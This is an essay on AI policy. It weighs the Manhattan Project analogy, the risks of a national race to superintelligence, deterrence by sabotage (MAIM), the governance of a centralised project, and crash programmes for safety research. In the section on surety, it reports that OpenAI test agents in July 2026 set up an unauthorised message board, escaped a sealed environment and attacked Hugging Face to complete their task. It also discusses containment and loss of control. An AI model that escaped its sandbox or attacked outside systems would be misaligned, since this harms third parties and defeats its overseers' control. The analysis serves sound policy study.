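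AI developers still have no theory of intelligence comparable to the nuclear physics behind the bomb. This has held them back less than one might have expected in 2019, because they have greatly improved their models by training them with more data and computing power and then testing what they can do. Bomb designers could not work that way, since every full test used up scarce plutonium. The missing theory probably matters more for safety than for the speed of progress, because developers can build a model without being able to predict how it will behave.

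Success is also harder to recognise in AI development. The July 1945 test showed clearly that the Manhattan Project's bomb worked. Martin and Halina point out that researchers still disagree about what counts as general intelligence in animals, so a test for AGI is unlikely to satisfy everyone. The US-China commission illustrated the problem when it gave two definitions of AGI in one sentence.

AI development also has no obvious end point. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its standing, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. The commission's recommendation to race to AGI assumes there is a finishing line, but two rivals could each believe they had crossed it.

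In his Federation of American Scientists essay against loose talk of Manhattan Projects, Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a possible alternative, because government laboratories, universities and companies worked on it together and its main products were tools for later research. The Genesis Mission, with its shared platform and hundreds of grants, resembles the Human Genome Project much more than it resembles the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein would reserve the wartime comparison for existential threats on the scale of a feared Nazi atomic bomb. Some people who warn about superintelligence believe it is such a threat, so his objection applies less to them than to the energy secretary.

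### When more money helps

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) accepted that AGI research was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project, but noted that this could change and proposed a way to tell when it had. In their account, a crash programme helps only once a field has a known path to its goal and its main obstacle is a lack of resources.

Levin and Maas give the example of the United States in 1932. If the government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics that year, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody could have told it what to buy. A decade later, physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas call this divisibility the problem's "surface area". They say a field is on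 the "runway" when the surface area is large enough for a huge injection of money to bring success within several years.

In "Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas used "runway" to mean a period when the path to AGI is clear enough that a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly speed its completion. They described three possibilities: AI might not have reached the runway, it might already be on it, or it might never have one, because AGI could come from a single late discovery that costs almost nothing to apply. They thought the first most likely. They also listed six kinds of evidence for judging the question, and several look very different in 2026.

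The biggest change is in how companies and governments behave. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which Levin and Maas took as a sign that the field was immature. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's $600 billion plan suggests that AI has reached the point where a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly speed up the development of AGI. They also warned that funders make mistakes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, long before anyone knew what AGI would require. Today's companies also have products to sell, so their spending may reflect expected revenue more than confidence about AGI.

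Another kind of evidence is whether progress depends more on equipment or on insight. Some of the best support for equipment mattering more comes from an article hostile to the industry, The Nation's *The Great AI Grift*. It describes large-scale AI as "brute-force resource consumption" more than scientific advance, and quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that the breakthrough came from combining the algorithm with huge amounts of data and computing power. Levin and Maas would expect to see this on a runway, since progress that comes from resources should speed up with more of them.

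Another question in the comparison is whether researchers know how much progress a given amount of money buys. AI developers can estimate how much a larger training run will reduce a model's prediction errors. They can predict much less accurately which new abilities will result, and those abilities are what a government would be paying for.

Software developers get feedback quickly because they can run many tests in a day. Feedback on physical work is slower. The Hindustan Times columnist mentions that OpenAI's Astra model produced a schematic of a jet engine for one user, but expects that a human would have to intervene repeatedly if it tried to set up the factory.

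AI development has less of the Manhattan Project's variety of approaches than the number of competitors suggests. Groves's methods of making bomb material relied on different physical processes, so one could fail without stopping the rest. The leading AI companies largely train the same kind of model, so a limitation in that approach would delay them all.

AI does worst on the remaining indicator, a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. Researchers have not agreed on such a list, and it is hard to see how they could while they disagree about what AGI is.

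Automated research could make such a list less important. Levin and Maas assumed that discoveries depend on human talent, and that doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of advances. AI companies now report that their models do a growing part of their research. If so, a company can buy research labour by buying chips, and thousands of copies of a model can try different approaches at once. But if the models mostly run experiments that people have designed, good ideas will remain scarce. Most of the evidence on how much the models contribute comes from the companies, which have an interest in the answer.

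These signs suggest that money speeds up AI development, though with less certainty about the result than Groves had. Investors are already supplying the money. Spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's plan comes to $120 billion a year, almost exactly what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost at the same share of today's GDP. Levin and Maas defined a government sprint as a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones, more than they thought private funders could supply. Ten times OpenAI's plan would now be about 4% of US GDP a year, and a hundred times would be about 40%, the share the country spent on defence in 1945.

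A government that only matched the Manhattan Project's spending would therefore be one of many large investors in AI. It might still want a national project in order to control AI, but it would need to spend far more to make AI arrive much sooner.

### Secrets, chips and copies

Martin and Halina attribute the Manhattan Project's concentration of experts partly to luck, since many of the physicists had fled Europe in the 1930s, and partly to compulsion. They suspect that most people who call for an AI Manhattan Project would be appalled if the government took experts from their jobs and put them in a remote laboratory under wartime secrecy. Aschenbrenner would not be, because he considers guarded sites necessary. Levin and Maas think a modern project could do without such sites and might consist of secret support for private companies in many places.

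Wellerstein doubts that the Manhattan Project's secrecy was effective. Soviet intelligence infiltrated the project deeply, and he attributes Germany and Japan's ignorance of it largely to their poor spying in the United States. The Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and factories before it could test a bomb in 1949. A thief who copied a finished AI model could skip that stage, so an AI project would lose much more of its lead from leaks of the same size.

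Secrecy also left the wartime government unprepared for post-war questions about atomic energy. It appointed a small committee to consider them only in May 1945, and the country came out of the war without a coherent policy. Public argument about the bomb began after Hiroshima. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that *One World or None*, a collection of warnings by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946. The public is already arguing about AI while companies are still building it, an advantage that a secret national project could end.

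The case for borrowing from nuclear policy is strongest for physical inputs. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) compare advanced chips with enriched uranium and plutonium. All three are hard to make, and few countries have them in quantity. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

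The resemblance weakens once a model exists. Every additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, while anyone can copy an openly released model. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also remove such a model's safeguards cheaply. Restrictions on chips can limit who trains the most advanced models, but they do little about older ones people have already downloaded.

Nuclear policy also relies on a distinction between civilian and military work that AI lacks. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which can run reactors without the enrichment or reprocessing that bomb-making requires. The same AI system that helps a chemist design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

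Klyman and Piliero want rules for conduct because they do not expect governments to contain the technology. One of their models is the agreement under which American and Soviet warships notified each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly notify each other of AI incidents or very large training runs. They also suggest that AI policy could learn from aviation and medicines, which are heavily regulated.

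### A product that the public uses and that can act

In a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons compares the release of an AI model with the launch of a nuclear weapon. The US president can order a launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that others may use to cause harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that the companies need binding oversight. On this point, the nuclear comparison supports regulation, which would not require a national project.

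She then applies the American military's standard of "surety", which requires that nuclear weapons be safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies make money by distributing their products widely, so they could hardly meet that standard without changing their business. Their products can also take actions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in what it believed was a sealed computer environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, broke out of the environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to complete their assigned task.

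An AI model may look for a way around its safeguards, while a nuclear weapon does not, and this is probably the most important difference for safety policy. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union, which are coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for an equivalent for AI. Such a lock would help against thieves and terrorists, but it would not be enough against a model that does something its authorised users never wanted. Gibbons asks for stricter test environments, delays before the release of more capable models and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

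Martin and Halina did find one strong likeness, that the people who build a technology have little say over its use. In the Franck Report of 1945, physicists in Chicago predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it anyway. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, from December 2026, draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The history supports both views at different dates. Szilard helped start the American programme in 1939, but by 1945 he and his colleagues could not control what it had produced. AI researchers whose companies still decide what to release are arguably closer to Szilard's position in 1939.

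### What a defender needs to match

Defenders of the comparison can reply that an analogy needs to match only on the features its conclusion depends on. For a decision about how seriously a government should take AI, those features are arguably the stakes, the speed of development and the interest of powerful states. Whether companies or governments fund the work hardly matters for that decision.

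The defenders have a good case on those features. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. State interest is also clear, since President Trump's June order asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review powerful new models. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that worries about AI were not as great as the wartime fear, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now speak of existential risk.

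Urgency is an awkward feature for a defender of the comparison to choose, however, because the Manhattan Project's urgency rested partly on a mistake. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. That same month, Roosevelt gave the Army responsibility for construction. Gibbons recalls that Einstein came to see signing the 1939 letter as the biggest regret of his life.

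The features that justify attention do not also justify a national project. To justify one, a defender of the analogy needs to show that the government can take command, the goal is clear and money is the main thing missing. AI differs from the bomb on all three. Other defenders choose features that require less. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies talent and steady research funding as the real lessons. The role of refugees in building the bomb supports the first, but the project's funding was not steady, as its spending fell by more than two-thirds between 1944 and 1946.

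Many of the likenesses that defenders find come from the Cold War, not the Manhattan Project. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth borrows two images for AI from the 1950s and later: Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle, either of which can kill the other only by risking its own life, and Thomas Schelling's two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Tooze makes the related point that the kind of existential risk now discussed in Silicon Valley entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb.

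The Manhattan Project and the Cold War offer different lessons. The United States built the bomb when no rival was close to having one, and people cite the project in favour of building. In the Cold War, both sides had the weapon and had to live with it. Ferguson, who takes the nuclear comparison very seriously, wants strategic doctrine and arms control for AI, neither of which the United States had when it dropped the bomb.

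## Would a national race to build advanced AI make a country safer?

People who want their own country to reach superintelligence first usually cite national security. They expect superintelligence to give its owner enough military advantage to defeat any other state, including one with nuclear weapons. They expect a rival to build it whatever anyone else does, so a country that holds back gives the advantage away. They also think a country with a long lead can use some of that time to take precautions.

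Aschenbrenner makes all three claims. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Even a government that wants only to survive, not to dominate anyone, could accept the argument, because a promise not to compete offers little protection if a hostile state might soon be able to disable the country's nuclear forces.

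### The assumptions behind a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the military assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else they imply. They argue that a military advantage is decisive only if it arrives quickly and cancels the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals would keep up or step in before the gap became dangerous. But a sudden leap that cancels nuclear deterrence threatens the survival of every state that lacks the technology. A rival government that understood this would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping the war stayed limited.

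Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a country to race without running this risk. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing either, so there would be no reason to hurry. The country might hide the project, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would probably give it away. Or the rivals might hold off because they thought they could still win, but then the race would have to be close, and no country would have enough of a lead to slow down and take precautions. This seriously weakens the case for racing, since a lead long enough to allow for caution is also long enough to tempt a rival to attack.

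Loss of control also becomes more likely, because AI would have to improve extremely fast for one country to pull away from all the others, leaving little time to develop and test methods of control. The consequences would be worse too, because the system could overpower the army of the country that built it as well as those of its rivals. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They add that the few people in charge of such a system would also gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy in a country that raced to protect it.

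A supporter of racing could instead make a weaker claim, that superintelligence would bring a large advantage but not a decisive one. If so, rivals would have less reason to attack, but the case for racing would also be weaker. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a government seeking a general technological lead, and they think it can do so without racing to build superintelligence.

Another reply is that the danger gives neither country a reason to hold back, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

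The more a state values mutual restraint, the less it needs to trust its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, *p* would have to be above one in two. Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still support restraint if both governments think a race would be terrible.

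The argument depends on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If a government thought a lone winner would get 12, it would face a prisoner's dilemma again and would race whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low partly by assuming that states care about survival above all, a view that international relations scholars call defensive realism. A government that hoped for lasting supremacy, or was confident of keeping control, would assign different payoffs.

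Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about checking compliance. They cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman arguing that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance tend to reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect than most weapons programmes, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on it. But the companies that come closest to such a project also sell their models to the public, so inspectors might struggle to distinguish it from commercial work. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make an agreement harder to police.

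### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) also expect rivals to interfere with any bid for superintelligence. They propose to turn this into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so each would sabotage a project that seemed about to give the other a monopoly. Governments that expected such sabotage would have little to gain from seeking a monopoly.

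The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts beforehand to stop a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

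Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these threats predictable. States would agree on a ladder of responses that starts with covert sabotage and open cyberattacks and leaves physical attacks as a last resort. They would tell each other which activities would provoke a response, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack could be carried out without killing civilians, and in time they would allow inspections.

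Deterrence depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side would know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, as they did when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Development also takes place at many sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond. The spying needed to monitor a rival's project also makes the project easier to copy.

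Arnold worries that governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI efforts. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, and order an attack. Or they might miss a new model design until it was too late. Each government would know that the other could make these mistakes, and might strike first for fear of being attacked.

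Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also object that the threat may not deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so a determined government may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the government spend money and time on protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the smaller claim that the threat is useful for slowing a rival down and exposing its plans. The threat would still not guarantee that nobody will race.

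Protecting the data centres could also make the world more dangerous. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher describe a narrow safe range, in which security is good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for foreign governments to watch the work and interfere with it.

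Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are really about races to superintelligence, with or without their scheme, MAIM. They have a point about whether racing makes a country safer, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The scheme's critics have shown that it may fail to keep the peace, and if they are right, racing is even more dangerous for a country.

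In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a computing project. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise the stakes in any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

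### Three risks, and the evidence about China

The "triple risk" in the paper's title consists of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the technology. The risk of losing gets less attention than it should. The United States has no guarantee of winning, and if American talk of a race pushes China into one it would not otherwise have joined, the United States may face the defeat it was trying to avoid.

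Rendall and colleagues add to the worry about deliberate attacks. Governments can count missiles, but they have no good way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. Competition would also encourage them to automate more military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would bring less of an advantage, but fear of a disarming strike might still lead governments to act hastily in a crisis.

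Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI carries the risk of losing control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race takes time and money away from alignment and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on the problem together. It also gives too much influence to the least worried developer, because if several developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the one who goes ahead decides for the rest.

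Rendall and colleagues then take up Aschenbrenner's claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". For a lead to provide that room, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules. Its leaders would also have to want to use their lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little sign of that. Even with a long lead, a government that has told its citizens for years that it must win may find it difficult to stop.

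The case for racing relies heavily on the belief that China will build superintelligence anyway. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to build it first. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from lighter regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

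This evidence is limited because Chinese leaders would not announce a secret programme, and Arnold points out that China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government and are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that nobody could hide a project of this size, the lack of visible signs is some evidence that China has no such project. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that China is certainly racing, but not to predict what China will do next year. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American belief takes hold.

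### Two races against rivals who had dropped out

The United States has twice run a crash programme against a rival that had decided against one. Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, partly because it expected a bomb to take too long and needed its scarce raw materials and labour for other weapons. Another reason was that Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, could not rule out a chain reaction setting fire to the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project began its most expensive phase a few months later, and until Germany surrendered, many of its scientists believed they were racing Hitler.

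The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. A month later the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

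Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the fear of a Soviet lead "was based on illusion". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged that fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The new figures also troubled Ellsberg because the Soviet Union could have built far more missiles in those years and had chosen not to, which cast doubt on the assumption that it was preparing to conquer the world.

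Governments on the other side have made the same error. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. But the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat, and partly for that reason it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A Chinese official who reads American speeches about winning the AI race could easily draw a similar conclusion.

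Szilard does not deserve blame for not knowing what Hitler would decide three years after the Einstein letter. He knew that German chemists had discovered fission, that Germany had excellent physicists, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would be a catastrophe, so it was sensible to urge the American government to investigate. Opponents of an AI race also choose these examples because the fears proved false, but intelligence agencies underestimate rivals too. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years after the war to build an atomic bomb, and it took four.

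The more useful criticism is that the Manhattan Project outlasted the threat that had justified it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition in which Szilard recalled the project's original purpose, defence against a German bomb, and asked the president to limit the bomb's use. But by then the project had a new target, Japan. An American AI project could likewise continue after it became clear that China was not racing, unless its founders had said in advance what evidence would make them stop.

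### Weighing the two mistakes

A government can race when it does not need to, or hold back when a rival is about to win. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be at least as bad as losing control, they will build it themselves.

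That example can be extended with a few more illustrative numbers. Suppose that loss of control, a major war and a rival's superintelligence would each be a loss of 100 points for the country, and that no two happen together. Suppose also that racing is certain to keep the rival from getting there first, which is a generous assumption, but brings a 5% chance of war. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing has an expected loss of 15 points. Holding back has an expected loss of 20, so racing is better by 5 points. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of losing control, and for a rival who is much less likely to build superintelligence.

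| Chance of losing control in a race | Value of racing if the rival has a 20% chance of building it | Value of racing if the rival has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +10 | −5 |
| 10% | +5 | −10 |
| 15% | 0 | −15 |
| 20% | −5 | −20 |
| 30% | −15 | −30 |

In the middle column, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 15%. In the right-hand column, it is never worthwhile, because the danger of war alone cancels the benefit. Learning whether the rival is really trying can therefore matter as much as progress on alignment, and it costs far less than a race. During the missile gap, American officials believed they were in the middle column when they were probably in the right-hand one.

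The example treats foreign domination and loss of control as equally bad, and many people would not. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees with him should stop racing at a much lower chance of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would make the opposite judgment. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that some officials in a race would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

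The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones, but they show that the case for racing depends on three conditions: the rival is likely to build superintelligence, the racing country is likely to control its own, and the race does not start a war. Evidence for the first is currently weak, and experts disagree widely about the second.

The consequences of racing needlessly and of holding back by mistake also differ from those in 1942. The needless race for the bomb brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier but left the United States in control of them, whereas a needless race for superintelligence could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Holding back by mistake could be terrible too, but a country that keeps watching its rival has some chance to change its mind, while it may have no way to regain control of a superintelligence.

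### Would a single project be safer?

American companies would race each other even without a foreign rival, and a national project could end that contest. It could also protect its models better, as Aschenbrenner argues. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing model weights without help from their own government. If the work became too dangerous, a president could halt one government project more easily than several companies that each feared losing customers to the others.

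Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI. They accept part of this case, agreeing that a national project would allow central safeguards and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But they define such a project as a race to establish American control over AI worldwide, and they rate it poorly on most risks.

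| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are judgements by two researchers who already favour a halt, and a supporter of centralisation would surely dispute some of them. Comparing the first two rows is still useful. Barnett and Scher think that moving from companies to a racing national project would reduce misuse but increase the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, while the risk of losing control would remain high. Ending competition between companies does not help much if it starts fiercer competition between countries.

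The better security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman point out that a project gathered in one place is easier for an enemy to destroy in a single attack. A rival that could no longer see inside it might also assume the worst. The secrecy that protects the models from theft would therefore weaken the mutual visibility that deterrence by sabotage depends on.

Katzke and Futerman's strongest objection to a centralised project is that it would concentrate power. Democracies are protected partly because a leader who wants to break the law needs other people's help, and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. The people who controlled a superintelligence might not need that help. Katzke and Futerman conclude that such a system would have to follow constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to. Working out how to build one would take political thought and public debate as well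 as engineering, and a secret race leaves little time for that thought or debate.

A defender of centralisation can fairly reply that leaving superintelligence to a company would also concentrate power, in an unelected executive. A president faces Congress, the courts and voters, but this favours a government project only if they can see what it is doing and stop it. The wartime Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what it was, so public ownership alone does not guarantee oversight.

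Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could reduce the risks if it centralised AI development, but takes no position on whether it should. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid important steps, such as training a new model. The project would set limits in advance beyond which work must stop, and both the leaders and the technical staff could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Internal auditors would examine how the managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

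Warnings would also have to reach the top quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent messages to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Project staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint rather than just file it.

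Some of her conditions concern the race itself. The project would track foreign progress, prepare for threats of military action and develop technology for checking compliance with an international agreement. It would plan from the start how the country would use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty, though she admits this might prove impossible. Its leaders would keep the option of abandoning the attempt to build AGI quickly if they found they could not do so safely.

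These conditions would make a centralised project safer but slower, so they suit a government that is willing to lose some of its lead. A government that centralised AI development because it feared losing to China would be tempted to waive the conditions whenever the race looked close. Congress would need to give the board its powers before the project began, while it could still refuse funding.

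## Could a crash programme be aimed at AI safety instead?

A government could also spend on a wartime scale without racing anyone, by funding research into how to control advanced AI. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst in Washington, proposed this in Politico in May 2023 and set out the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in 2026, and Hammond thought ordinary rule-making would be too slow to prepare for it.

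### What the proposals would fund

Hammond gave the project five functions. It would bring together the heads of the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would build air-gapped government data centres, meaning ones with no connection to outside networks. It would require the companies to collaborate on alignment research and to train and test their riskiest models in those data centres. It would give academics access to large models for interpretability research, the study of how models work inside. It would also give government agencies a platform for training their own models, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

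Most commercial work would carry on as before. A company that wanted to build something a little more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. Only the most dangerous research would move to the government's sites.

Hammond's safety project would itself build very powerful AI. He wanted the government to train models far beyond what companies could then afford, including some it had reason to think dangerous. This would reveal the models' abilities years before such models reached the market. Researchers could also train a model to behave badly and study the result. Hammond accepted that such a training run might produce a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. That preference relies heavily on the controls, and after OpenAI's agents escaped from their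 test environment in July 2026, a government would need strong proof that its own containment worked.

Hammond argues on economic grounds that the market underfunds this research. Knowledge of how AI models work and fail is largely a public good, because it benefits everyone, including the competitors of whoever paid for it. In the study he uses as an example, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 received explanations that accounted for at least 80% of what they did. Developers might be able to make models easier to understand by accepting worse performance, but no company was rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such models.

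Hammond compared the upper estimate for GPT-4's training cost, $200 million, with the Manhattan Project's total cost of $24 billion, adjusted for inflation. He argued that the government could outspend the market many times over for "pocket change". That argument is much weaker now, because OpenAI alone plans to spend five times the Manhattan Project's total every year, and a government with $24 billion would struggle to stay ahead of the companies. The public-good argument holds up better, because much of the research that companies neglect does not require the world's largest model.

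In the same month, a sociologist writing in Salon proposed an international "San Francisco Project", more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. It was meant as an alternative to a pause in AI development, which seemed politically impossible. The project could be a single isolated laboratory, a set of large grants to universities, or cash prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment. The sociologist insisted that it stay "laser-focused on safety and alignment" so that it did not advance AI capabilities, a condition Hammond's training runs would fail.

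In *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time of Trump's return to office, the technology entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt agrees with the US-China commission that America needs a Manhattan Project for AI. But he wants it to put massive funding into many neglected approaches to alignment at once. He argues that an unaligned American system would threaten the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese one.

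*An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, would instead have the major powers pay for a joint effort without controlling it. Respected scientists would govern it, and companies would contribute staff and computing power and accept limits on their own research. To attract members, the project would give only early participants immediate access to its discoveries. The author calls the plan "naive and incomplete". This incentive is a weakness because governments would join to get powerful technology before others, and one of the project's main aims, a unified theory of general intelligence, would probably help people build AI as well as control it.

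### What has happened since 2023

Funders have paid for more alignment research, though not as a crash programme. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) lists OpenAI's grants for work on the safety of superhuman AI, $336 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the UK's Alignment Project, supported by governments, companies and philanthropists. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, objects to these priorities because it thinks treating superintelligence as inevitable pushes aside more pressing questions, such as democratic governance.

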